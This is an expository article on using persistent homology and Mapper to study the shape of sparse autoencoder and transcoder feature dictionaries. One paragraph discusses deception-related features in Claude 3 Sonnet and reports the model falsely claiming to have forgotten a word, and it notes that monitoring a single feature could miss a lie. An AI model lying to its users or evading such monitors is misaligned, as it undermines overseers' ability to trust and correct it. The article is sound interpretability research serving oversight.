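# What topological data analysis can reveal about the structure of learned feature dictionaries

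## Feature dictionaries and the shapes they might contain

Topological data analysis is a family of mathematical methods for describing the shape of a set of points, including how many separate pieces it has, whether it branches, and whether it closes into a loop or surrounds an empty space. The two best-known methods are persistent homology, which records the distances at which pieces, loops and empty spaces appear and vanish, and Mapper, which condenses a large set of points into a graph. Biologists and neuroscientists were the first to use them, and more recently researchers have applied them to the insides of large language models, especially feature dictionaries.

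A feature dictionary is a collection of learned elements called features. A second, simpler network breaks a model's internal activity into these features, many of which match a recognisable concept, such as a city or a kind of programming error. The larger dictionaries hold millions of unordered features, too many for anyone to read through. Researchers who apply topology to them hope that the features form a shape that an overseer could use to find the parts that matter.

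### Neurons, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this running total, the residual stream, as a shared memory for the whole model. An activation vector is the list of numbers at one place in the model for one token. It often has thousands of entries, and one can picture it as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension per entry.

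Part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network whose units are called neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a model by working out what each neuron responds to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that is active for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so their directions have to overlap, but this does little harm as long as few of the concepts occur at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect with a small network that had to store five inputs in two dimensions. When the inputs were rare enough, the network stored all five, in directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

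A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It has two halves. For each feature i, the encoder holds a vector eᵢ and a number bᵢ, and computes how active the feature is on an activation vector x:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or active by some positive amount. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector. It takes the decoder vector dᵢ of every active feature, scales it by the feature's activation, and adds everything up together with a constant b₀:

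x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small, on average, over a very large sample of activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation and so favours using few features. The coefficient λ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder vector, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to compensate. Some other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features on each token.

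This form of the loss comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Any study of a dictionary's shape therefore misses up to 35% of the variance. It would also include dead features unless the analyst removed them, because they still have decoder vectors. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

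The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as one feature. In an example of what researchers call feature splitting, one San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, all pointing in similar directions.

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common, known as an automatic explanation. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score how well passages fitted the proposed descriptions of four hand-picked features. Passages with strong activations fitted well, and those with weak activations fitted less well. The researchers also forced features to unusual values. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which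 is decent evidence that the feature affects the model's output and is not merely a pattern in the text.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder architecture as an SAE, but it imitates a step of the model's computation instead of describing a state of the model. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) change only the target, so that the transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input and the reconstruction error becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖². Transcoder features seem about as readable as SAE features. When the researchers rated 50 of each without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

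Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It therefore has a decoder vector for each of those layers, and comparing two features requires either joining their vectors end to end or picking a single layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder and got the same next token on half of a varied set of prompts. A transcoder can match a model's outputs without using the same mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known chain of steps, which the transcoder replaced with a sum of shortcuts that the sparsity penalty favored.

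Transcoders, at least, add less to the neurons they replace than most researchers assumed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder both align with one neuron. In the models' late layers, such features typically account for around half or more of all feature activations. Judged only by their strongest activations, neurons were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, though they did worse over the wider range. Transcoders kept a clear lead on very specific patterns. For particular two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was active on the phrase about three times in four, and the best-matching neuron almost never was. Templeton and colleagues had earlier found little resemblance between features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, but their SAEs read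 the residual stream, where the output of many layers is already mixed.

### Three point clouds from one dictionary

Topological methods start from a point cloud, a finite set of points with distances between them. A dictionary does not come with a point cloud, and there are at least three reasonable ways to build one, which can give different results.

The most common point cloud is the decoder cloud, in which every feature is a point and two features are close if their decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. Encoder vectors would be a poor substitute. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that they work as gates, shaped by the need to keep features off most of the time,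 while decoder vectors carry the content that a feature writes. Neighbours in the decoder cloud tend to be related in meaning. Around the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, then Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and further out tourist spots such as the Isle of Skye.

The points in the co-activation cloud are again features, but two features are close if they tend to be active in the same places in a body of text. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, built one from a 16,000-feature SAE on Gemma-2-2b. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, cut them into blocks of 256 tokens and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same block. From these counts they computed several measures of association, including the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

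Each point in the activation cloud comes from one token and is the sum of only a chosen group of features' contributions at that token, Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ. The cloud shows what the group reconstructs together, which may be a curve or a surface that no single feature describes.

Suppose, for example, that feature A is active on lies told by characters in novels, feature B on false figures in company accounts, and feature C on the punctuation of spoken dialogue. The decoder vectors of A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and those of A and C are orthogonal. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, each feature is active in 100. A and B are never active in the same document, while A and C are both active in 90. The phi coefficient is then about −0.11 for A and B and 0.89 for A and C. The two deception features are therefore close together in the decoder cloud but far apart in the co-activation cloud, where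 A is next to C instead.

If A weakens as C strengthens, so that the squares of their activations always add up to 1, and their decoder vectors have length 1, the tokens in their activation cloud form a quarter of a circle. The decoder cloud does not show this arc, because it contains the same two points at a right angle whether the activations form an arc, a straight line or a scatter. A full circle around the origin would take at least three features, because activations cannot be negative.

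Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine the two kinds of closeness in one formula. They multiply the overlap of two decoder vectors by how often both features are active together and by how strongly. In the example, A and B score zero because they are never active together, even though their vectors overlap, which the paper calls "unrealized overlap". A and C are constantly active together but also score zero, because their vectors do not overlap. Since the product is the same in both cases, there is good reason to keep the factors separate. In real dictionaries the two clouds match loosely. Li and colleagues found that groups of co-active features also sit together in the decoder cloud far more than chance would predict.

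Decoder geometry is even more loosely tied to cause and effect. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) searched the small model Pythia-160M for cases where a feature already in the residual stream and a feature added by the MLP jointly predicted a third. Removing the MLP's feature strongly changed the third in 38,125 cases, and in 88% of these neither contributor had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the third. A more limited check on Gemma-3-4B gave 54%. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a decoder vector can also be in exactly the right place while its feature is hardly ever active, because a separate part of the SAE controls when features activate.

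### What a shape could mean

The simplest shape is a cluster, which naturally suggests a family of related concepts. Near an immunology feature, Templeton and colleagues saw separate clusters for weakened immune systems, for particular diseases, and for vaccines and laboratory techniques, with legal immunity well away from them. A cluster may also be just the result of feature splitting, as when a large dictionary divides one concept into eleven features.

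A branch suggests a gradation. Features might run from specific to general, or from mild to severe, and a graph of the dictionary would show them as an arm leading away from the main body. A loop suggests a cyclic concept, such as the days of the week, but it can also form without one. The five inputs in the toy model had no cyclic order, and their directions formed a pentagon because that is an efficient way to fit five directions into a plane.

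Voids, the hollow spaces inside closed surfaces, are harder to interpret. A void could appear because features represent positions on a globe, or because the dictionary is missing features, which leaves gaps that don't reflect how the model arranges what it knows. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London boroughs in their largest SAE, even though Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them.

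For safety, a family of related features matters more than any single feature. Claude 3 Sonnet had separate features for secrecy, treacherous turns, biding one's time and hiding strength, and influence and manipulation, rather than one deception feature. It also had a feature for inner conflict, which nobody had been looking for. This feature was active just before the model falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, and turning it up made the model admit that it could not forget. An overseer who monitors or suppresses only the secrecy feature may miss a lie that involves related features, and the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features split. Searching with well-chosen prompts, the main method at the time, finds features that someone already thought to look for. A map that put the whole family in one region would help overseers find the others.

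It would still map concepts rather than behavior. Templeton and colleagues stress that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. They also warn that another dictionary might group the concepts around dishonesty differently.

### The model, the SAE or the analysis

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists feature geometry among the things that dictionary learning leaves unexplained. The method treats a model's activity as a bag of features and doesn't explain why some features are neighbours or why the whole collection is laid out as it is. Topological methods might fill this gap, provided the layout is really a property of the model.

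Some of the structure in a feature dictionary probably comes from the SAE rather than from the concepts it represents. An SAE with the wrong sparsity setting mixes correlated concepts into the same features, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that this mixing raises the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. The dictionary then looks more tightly clustered than the concepts are. Architecture also matters. Costa and Tolooshams found that SAEs whose encoder and decoder must share the same vectors push co-active features towards right angles, while SAEs with a free encoder let them point in more similar directions.

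Sensitivity to random initialisation is perhaps the most serious worry. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, hardly more than the 20,480 signed neurons in the layer. In one training setup, the encoder vectors of features unrelated to neurons had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions. If decoder vectors behave the same way, much of the point cloud they form is left over from initialisation. In another kind of transcoder, however, most of the live features had moved a good deal from their starting directions. Two dictionaries with different features could also still share a shape, if their features were different points along the same curve. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check for this.

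The analyst also chooses which point cloud to study, which features to leave out, and how close two points must be to count as near. Li and colleagues got visibly different groupings from the same SAE when they changed the measure of co-activation, although a region for code and mathematics appeared every time.

A cluster, branch, loop or void can come from the model, the SAE or the analysis. If it comes from the model, it should reappear when someone retrains the dictionary from a new random start or with a different architecture. If it changes with the sparsity setting, it more likely comes from the SAE. If the same procedure also finds it in shuffled data, it is an artifact of the analysis.

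## How persistent homology and Mapper work

Persistent homology and Mapper both use the distances between points, which can be computed in any of the three clouds. Two decoder vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. In the co-activation cloud, the same formula gives the distance between two features, with their phi coefficient in place of c. In the earlier example, features A and C are 0.47 apart, and A and B are 1.49 apart.

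Suppose, as an example small enough to work through by hand, that a dictionary has seven features, one for each day of the week, whose decoder vectors have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin. Real models contain rougher versions of this circle. The distance between vectors is 0.868 for neighbouring days, 1.564 for days two steps apart, and 1.950 for days three steps apart. There are no other distances, because four steps one way round the circle are three steps the other way.

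### From distances to a barcode

Persistent homology connects points in order of distance and records how the shape changes. At a given scale t, draw an edge between every two points that are at most t apart. Wherever three points are all within t of one another, fill in the triangle between them, and for four such points fill in the solid tetrahedron, and so on upwards. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex. In the notation of Bauer (2019), in *Ripser*, it is

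Rips_t(X) = { S ⊆ X, S ≠ ∅ : d(x, y) ≤ t for all x, y in S }

Here X is the point cloud and each set S is a simplex, meaning a point, an edge, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Raising t can add simplices but never removes them. Some papers instead grow a ball of radius r around each point and connect points whose balls meet, which halves all the scale values below.

Homology counts the components, loops and voids of the complex at each scale, in dimensions 0, 1 and 2 respectively. To count loops, start with cycles, which are sets of edges that close up and leave no loose ends. The outline of a filled triangle is a cycle but does not count as a loop, because it can shrink to a point across the triangle. The outline of any filled region is a cycle too, which follows from a rule that Coskunuzer and Akçora (2024), in *Topological Methods in Machine Learning*, call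 a key principle of topology: a boundary has no boundary of its own. The number of loops is therefore the number of independent cycles minus the number of independent cycles that enclose something filled. The same subtraction works in every dimension k:

βₖ = dim ker ∂ₖ − rank ∂ₖ₊₁

The map ∂ₖ takes each k-dimensional simplex to its boundary. The first term counts independent cycles, and the second counts those that bound something.

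Below a scale of 0.868, the week is seven separate points. At 0.868, seven edges appear and form a heptagon, which is one component with one loop. At 1.564, seven more edges and seven filled triangles appear, each triangle joining three consecutive days. The edges now contain eight independent cycles, and the triangles fill seven of them, so one loop is left. Adamaszek (2011), in *Clique complexes and graph powers*, identifies this complex as a Möbius strip, which can shrink to a circle. At 1.950, every pair of days is within range, so every triangle fills in and the loop disappears.

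The barcode lists these events. Dimension 0 has seven bars, all starting at 0. Six end at 0.868, when the points merge, and one never ends. Dimension 1 has one bar, which starts at 0.868 and ends at 1.950, and dimension 2 has none.

A loop of points around a circle dies when the first triangle that surrounds the centre fills in. With seven evenly spaced points on a unit circle, the most even such triangle has corners two, two and three steps apart, so its longest side is 1.950. Six points allow an equilateral triangle, so the loop dies sooner. *Exact multi-parameter persistent homology of time-series data* (2022) shows that it is born at the length of the hexagon's side, 1, and dies at the length of its shortest diagonal, 1.732. Adamaszek points out that six points joined up to two steps apart form the surface of an octahedron, which is topologically a sphere. The barcode therefore has a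 void, shown as a bar in dimension 2, from 1.732 to 2, even though all six points lie on a flat circle. Adamaszek and Adams (2015), in *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle*, proved that this is part of a pattern in which the complex of a full circle turns into spheres of dimension 3, 5, 7 and so on as the scale grows. A bar in dimension 2 is therefore weak evidence for a hollow surface until someone has ruled out a circle.

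The loop's birth depends on the widest gap between neighbouring points. In a worked example in *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, 20 points sampled from a unit circle gave one loop, which was born at 0.85 and died at 1.79. With 20 evenly spaced points, the loop would have been born at 0.31. The uneven sample produced the loop only slightly earlier than seven evenly spaced points would have.

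### Dimension 0 is single-linkage clustering

Single-linkage clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest pair of members. Components of the Vietoris–Rips complex merge in the same way, since a single edge is enough to join them. Cutting the clustering at height t therefore gives the components at scale t.

The merging distances are also the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of connections that links all the points. Kruskal's algorithm builds this tree by going through the edges from shortest to longest and keeping an edge only if it joins two separate components. Each edge it keeps ends one bar in dimension 0. Bauer's program, Ripser, uses this algorithm for dimension 0. For the seven days of the week, the tree has six edges, each of length 0.868.

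So the bars in dimension 0 add nothing to single linkage, and they share its main weakness, chaining. Suppose a string of features leads from deception to theatre, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the next. All of them end up in one component at a scale of 0.77, even if the first and last features are orthogonal. Clusters found with persistent homology are single-linkage clusters, so researchers should compare them with the results of other clustering methods. In dimensions 1 and 2, persistent homology provides information that clustering cannot.

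### The stability theorem

Retraining a dictionary moves its decoder vectors, so it matters how much a barcode changes when the points do. The stability theorem gives a limit. For two point clouds X and Y in the same space, and in every dimension,

d_B(barcode of X, barcode of Y) ≤ 2 d_H(X, Y)

The Hausdorff distance, on the right, is the smallest δ such that every point of each cloud lies within δ of some point of the other. The bottleneck distance, on the left, is the largest difference between matching endpoints when the bars of the two barcodes are paired to make that difference as small as possible. A bar may also be left unpaired, in which case half its length counts as a difference. If no point moves by more than δ, the bars can be paired so that no endpoint moves by more than 2δ, and only bars of length 4δ or less can vanish. The factor of two arises because moving two points by δ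 each can change the distance between them by 2δ.

The weekday bar has a length of 1.082, so the loop survives if each of the seven features moves by less than 0.27. For decoder vectors of length 1, that means a cosine similarity of about 0.97 or more between each old vector and its replacement. This condition is strict but not necessary, and a loop may survive much larger movements. For example, if all seven vectors rotate together, the barcode does not change.

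The theorem offers little protection against extra points, because one new point far from all the others makes the Hausdorff distance large and the limit useless. In a decoder cloud, any feature at a right angle to the weekday plane is √2 ≈ 1.414 away from all seven days. At that scale it forms a filled triangle with every pair of neighbouring days, and the seven triangles close off the loop like a tent over a ring. The loop then dies at 1.414 instead of 1.950, and its bar is about half as long. Large dictionaries contain many features that are nearly orthogonal to any given plane, so a barcode of the whole decoder cloud would at best show the week as this shortened bar. That is a good reason to select a group of features before computing its barcode.

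### Mapper: lens, cover, clusters, graph

Mapper produces a graph that a person can look at, with features grouped into nodes. It dates from 2007 and has four steps:

1. Choose a lens, a function f that gives every point a number (or sometimes two).
2. Cover the range of f with overlapping intervals.
3. For each interval, take the points whose lens values fall inside it and cluster them. Each cluster becomes a node.
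4. Draw an edge between two nodes whenever their clusters have a point in common. This is possible because the intervals overlap.

The last step builds a structure called the nerve of a cover. The full nerve also has a filled triangle for every three clusters that share a point, a tetrahedron for every four, and so on, but most users draw only the graph.

For the week, the lens can be the horizontal coordinate in the plane of the circle, with Monday at the far right. Monday then has the value 1.00, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. Three intervals of length 1 cover these values with 30% overlap: −1 to 0, −0.3 to 0.7, and 0.4 to 1.4. Single linkage with a cut-off of 0.9 connects only neighbouring days. The left interval gives one cluster, Wednesday to Saturday. The middle interval gives two, Tuesday with Wednesday and Saturday with Sunday,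 because the top and bottom of the circle are far apart there. The right interval gives one, Sunday to Tuesday. Each middle cluster shares one day with the left cluster and another with the right cluster, so the graph is a ring of four nodes.

The ring depends heavily on the choice of intervals and lens. If the intervals have length 0.8 and overlap by only 10%, Tuesday and Sunday drop out of the middle one. The right-hand cluster then shares no day with any other, so the graph splits into a path of three nodes and one isolated node. The lens matters even more. Someone exploring an unfamiliar dictionary would not know which plane the week lies in, and might use how often each feature is active as the lens instead. If all seven days were active about equally often, they would land in the same interval, form a single cluster and become one node.

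In the ideal case of dense data, a continuous lens and fine intervals, Mapper approximates the Reeb graph. The Reeb graph of a continuous shape is made by collapsing each connected piece of a level set (all the points with one lens value) to a single point. A circle with a horizontal lens has a Reeb graph with one loop, which the first choice of intervals recovered. *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* (Madukpe, Ugoala and Zulkepli, 2025) lists the choices made in dozens of studies. The most common lens is principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions in which it varies most, and the most common clustering method is hierarchical. For many of the studies, the review lists no lens, and nobody can reproduce the graph without one.

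### Ball mapper and the week that never closes

*Ball mapper* (Dłotko, 2019) replaces the lens, the intervals and the clustering with one number, a radius ε. Its greedy algorithm takes points in the order given and never revisits a choice. It makes the first uncovered point a centre, marks every point in the ball of radius ε around it as covered, and repeats this with the next uncovered point until none remain. Each centre becomes a node, and two nodes share an edge if and only if at least one data point lies in both of their balls.

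If the first ball is centred on Monday and the radius is between 0.868 and 1.564, the ball covers Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. Wednesday is the next uncovered day, and its ball covers Tuesday to Thursday. Friday's ball then covers Thursday to Saturday, which completes the week. The Monday and Wednesday balls share Tuesday, and the Wednesday and Friday balls share Thursday. The Friday and Monday balls share no day, so the ring stays open. A different starting day or order only rotates the result, because three centres around seven points are always two, two and three steps apart.

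From a radius of 1.564, each ball covers five days, so the whole week can be covered with two balls, one centered on Monday and one on Thursday. From 1.950, one ball is enough.

| Scale or radius | Persistent homology | Greedy ball mapper |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.868 | Seven components | Seven isolated nodes |
| 0.868 to 1.564 | One component, one loop | Path of three nodes |
| 1.564 to 1.950 | One component, one loop | Two joined nodes |
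| 1.950 and above | One component, no loop | One node |

The nerve lemma helps explain the false void in the hexagon. Suppose a collection of reasonably well-behaved sets (open sets, for example) covers a space, and every set and every non-empty intersection of the sets is contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a point within itself. Then the full nerve is homotopy equivalent to the space, which means that one can deform into the other by stretching and squashing, and that the two have the same components, loops and voids. Solid balls in Euclidean space meet the condition because they and their non-empty intersections are convex. The nerve of balls around all the points, known as the Čech complex, is therefore homotopy equivalent to the union of the balls. The Vietoris–Rips complex takes less computation because it checks only pairs of points, but it can have features that the union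 lacks, such as the hexagon's false void.

Ball Mapper does not meet these conditions, because it covers a finite set of points instead of a continuous space and keeps only the edges of the nerve. *Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper* (Bulauan and Manzanares, 2026) therefore treats the graph as a descriptive summary and does not invoke the lemma. In the week example, at a radius of 1.3, Friday's and Monday's balls overlap on the circle between Saturday and Sunday, but no feature lies in the overlap, so Ball Mapper draws no edge between them. At 1.6, Monday's and Thursday's balls overlap in two separate places, one containing Tuesday and Wednesday and the other containing Saturday. The overlap is therefore not contractible, and a single edge cannot represent both pieces.

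Dłotko also describes a multi-scale version, which chooses the centres once, at the smallest radius, and keeps them as the balls grow. If that first radius is below 0.868, all seven days remain centres. When the radius reaches 0.868, each node connects to the two nearest nodes on each side, and the ring reappears as a graph with 14 edges and eight independent cycles, although the data has only one loop. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) warns that the number of cycles in a ball mapper graph mostly reflects how densely the balls cover the data.

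### How denser sampling restores the loop

Suppose many points lie evenly around a circle, and each ball covers its centre and the m nearest points on either side. Neighbouring centres must be at least m + 1 steps apart, or one ball would already have covered the other's centre. They can be at most 2m + 1 steps apart, or some point between them would be uncovered. Neighbouring balls share a point unless their centres are 2m + 1 steps apart. In the example of the seven days of the week, m is 1, so each spacing is two or three. Spacings of two can't add up to seven, so at least one spacing must be three, and the two balls there share no point.

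With 21 points and a radius of 0.9, m is 3. If the algorithm goes round the circle in order, it picks centres 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 steps apart, and the graph is a ring of five nodes. An unlucky order can still break the ring. If the first three centres are seven steps apart, their balls cover every point but don't overlap, so the graph is three isolated nodes. With 70 points, m rises to 10, going round in order gives a ring of six nodes, and only one of the eleven possible spacings between neighbouring centres would break the ring. Persistent homology also improves, because the loop is born earlier while its death stays close to 1.73.

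Dłotko tested ball mapper on 72 photographs of a cat figurine taken from different angles, treating each photograph as a point with 16,384 pixel values as its coordinates. The ball mapper graphs showed the ring at three different radii. But *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) advises computing both Mapper and ball mapper graphs for a range of parameters and for shuffled versions of the data, since neither kind of graph is reliably stable.

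For a feature dictionary, denser sampling may not be possible, because the decoder cloud can have only seven weekday points unless the SAE splits the features. The activation cloud has a point for every token, so it can be much denser. That helps only if some tokens fall between the days, because a thousand tokens clustered at seven places give the same open path.

Researchers also choose the radius partly for convenience. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a ball mapper view of SAE features from Gemma-2-2b. By default, their tool starts with a radius at the bend in the distribution of pairwise cosine distances, then shrinks it by a tenth at a time until no node holds more than five features, which keeps the picture readable. A radius chosen this way is sensible for browsing, but there is no reason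 to expect it to match the scale of any loop.

### What the computation costs

The amount of computation persistent homology requires depends on the number of simplices. According to *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020), n points have at most C(n, k + 1) simplices of dimension k, which is the number of ways to choose k + 1 of the points. Finding components requires only pairs of points, while finding loops requires triangles and finding voids requires tetrahedra. For ball mapper, Bulauan and Manzanares count one distance for each pair of centre and point, so the work is proportional to centres × points × dimensions. The last row of the table assumes one centre for every ten features.

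| | 16,000 features | 1 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, for components | 128 million | 500 billion |
| Triangles, for loops | 680 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Tetrahedra, for voids | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Distances for ball mapper | 26 million | 100 billion |

Ripser avoids storing most of these simplices and recomputes them as needed. Bauer used it on a desktop computer to find the loops in a 2,000-point cloud in 2.4 seconds. A cloud of 16,000 points has about 512 times as many triangles, so finding its loops would take about 20 minutes at the same rate, though running times vary a lot with the data. This makes it practical to compute loops for a dictionary of that size. Unless the analyst sets a maximum distance, it is impractical to compute voids at that size, or anything beyond components for a million features.

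Such a cut-off can greatly reduce the time and memory needed. Bauer computed loops and voids for 50,000 points on a torus in about two minutes, using 8 GB of memory, by ignoring all distances above 0.15. In a decoder cloud, most pairs of features are roughly orthogonal and so about 1.41 apart. A cut-off of 1.2 would exclude nearly all of these pairs, but it would show the birth of the weekday loop without its death. A cut-off of 1.5 would include almost every pair and save very little computation.

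Ball mapper needs much less computation and can feasibly handle a million features on a graphics processor, but its output may not summarise the data well. Bulauan and Manzanares ran it on 20,000 points in 50 dimensions, with the radius set so that a typical ball held about 50 points. A noisy curve gave about 1,700 nodes and 6,100 edges. A structureless Gaussian cloud gave about 6,400 nodes and 928,000 edges. Each node in the cloud's graph had nearly 300 edges on average, too many to read. They also found that approximate search methods, which skip some of the distances, were no faster at this size than a well-optimised exhaustive search and lost edges, most easily in the Gaussian cloud.

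Conventional Mapper falls in between. With 20 intervals and 50% overlap, 16,000 evenly spread features give about 1,600 per interval. Comparing all pairs within each interval requires about 26 million distance calculations in total, a fifth of the number needed to cluster the whole dictionary.

Subsampling is the usual way to reduce the computation in persistent homology. Farthest-point sampling, a common method, starts from any point and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. A thousand of these points, called landmarks, form only 166 million triangles. If every feature is within ε of a landmark, the stability theorem limits the error in each endpoint to 2ε. Dłotko makes a related argument for ball mapper's centres, which can also serve as landmarks.

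In a high-dimensional dictionary this limit may be useless. A feature whose closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.5 is at a distance of at least 1 from every other feature. Unless every such feature is a landmark, ε is at least 1 and the permitted error is at least 2, which is the largest possible distance between two vectors of length 1. Random subsampling can also drop members of small families. If an analyst keeps 1,000 of 16,000 features at random, the chance of keeping all seven weekdays is about 1 in 270 million.

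Subsampling therefore suits broad structure that thousands of features share. For a family of seven features, it makes more sense to select the features first and then compute the barcode. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* groups features by the similarity of their decoder vectors, builds an activation cloud for each group, reduces each cloud to 20 dimensions, and computes its barcode. The barcodes then take little compute, but the grouping step loses any loop whose features end up in two different groups.

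## When the methods miss or invent structure: theory and simulation

In the worked example, the seven weekday vectors lie exactly on a circle. Real decoder vectors in Gemma-2-2b have 2,304 dimensions. The circle takes up two of them, and whatever a vector contains in the other 2,302 is noise in a search for the circle. The easiest way to measure how much noise the methods tolerate is to simulate data with a known shape.

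### A circle in 50 dimensions

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1, embedded the circle in spaces of 2 to 50 dimensions, and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. They scored each barcode by the gap between its two longest one-dimensional bars, divided by the length of the longest. A score near 1 means one loop stands out. They set the score to 0 if every loop died at less than 1.25 times the scale at which it was born. In 50 dimensions, ordinary persistent homology scored 0 once σ reached about 0.2. With σ at 0.25, it found no persistent loop in spaces of about 30 dimensions or more.

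In the plane, noise of 0.25 blurs a circle but leaves it visible. In 50 dimensions the noise adds up across coordinates. If two points start at a distance D, their squared distance after the noise is on average

D² + 2σ²d

where d is the number of dimensions. With σ = 0.25 and d = 50, the second term is 6.25. Two points from the same spot on the circle end up about 2.5 apart, and two from opposite sides, which started 2 apart, end up about 3.2 apart. Individual distances also vary at random by about 0.25, so little of the circle is left in them. This effect is called distance concentration. As noisy dimensions accumulate, all distances approach the same value.

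Noise therefore obscures a loop differently in high dimensions than in two. In two dimensions, stray points land in the middle of the circle and the loop dies early. In 20 dimensions, the middle stays empty, but the loop is born late. In 50, births and deaths both move to larger scales, and the true loop can't be distinguished from spurious ones. Methods built to resist outliers did not help, and one of them, distance-to-measure, failed at an even lower noise level than the ordinary distance.

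These results are consistent with the stability theorem. The noise moves each point by about σ√d, or 1.77, which is more than the radius of the circle. At that noise level, the theorem guarantees only that bars longer than 7.1 survive, and the circle's bar is less than 2 long. The loop is lost at σ = 0.2 in 50 dimensions and at σ = 0.25 in 30, and in both cases the noise has about twice the squared length of the signal. As a rough rule for 1,000 points, the loop is lost once noise makes up two thirds of each point's squared length.

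Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) proved a related result for a fixed number of points. They assume that the true points occupy a small, fixed number of dimensions and that the noise is independent in every coordinate. As the number of dimensions goes to infinity, the births and deaths of loops and voids in the Vietoris–Rips barcode move ever further from their true values, but the lengths of the bars stay bounded, so the ratio of death to birth approaches 1. For the Čech barcode, the bottleneck distance from the true barcode grows without limit. The proof requires fewer points than dimensions, so it is relevant to a selected group of seven or even 700 features in Gemma-2-2b, but not to a whole dictionary of 16,000.

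### Remedies that use neighbours instead of distances

Hiraoka and colleagues suggest normalized principal component analysis, which projects the points onto their first few principal components and rescales the coordinates. The error in the births and deaths then stays bounded as dimensions are added, although it does not shrink to zero. The user has to know how many dimensions the true shape occupies, which is hard to determine for an unfamiliar dictionary.

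Damrich and colleagues found a remedy that does not need this number. Even when all distances are nearly equal, a point's nearest neighbours still tend to be its neighbours on the underlying shape. So they connect every point to its k nearest neighbours (15, in one example), discard the original distances, and let a random walker wander along the edges of the graph. Effective resistance measures how long the walker takes to get from one point to another and back:

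R(i, j) = (H(i, j) + H(j, i)) / vol(G)

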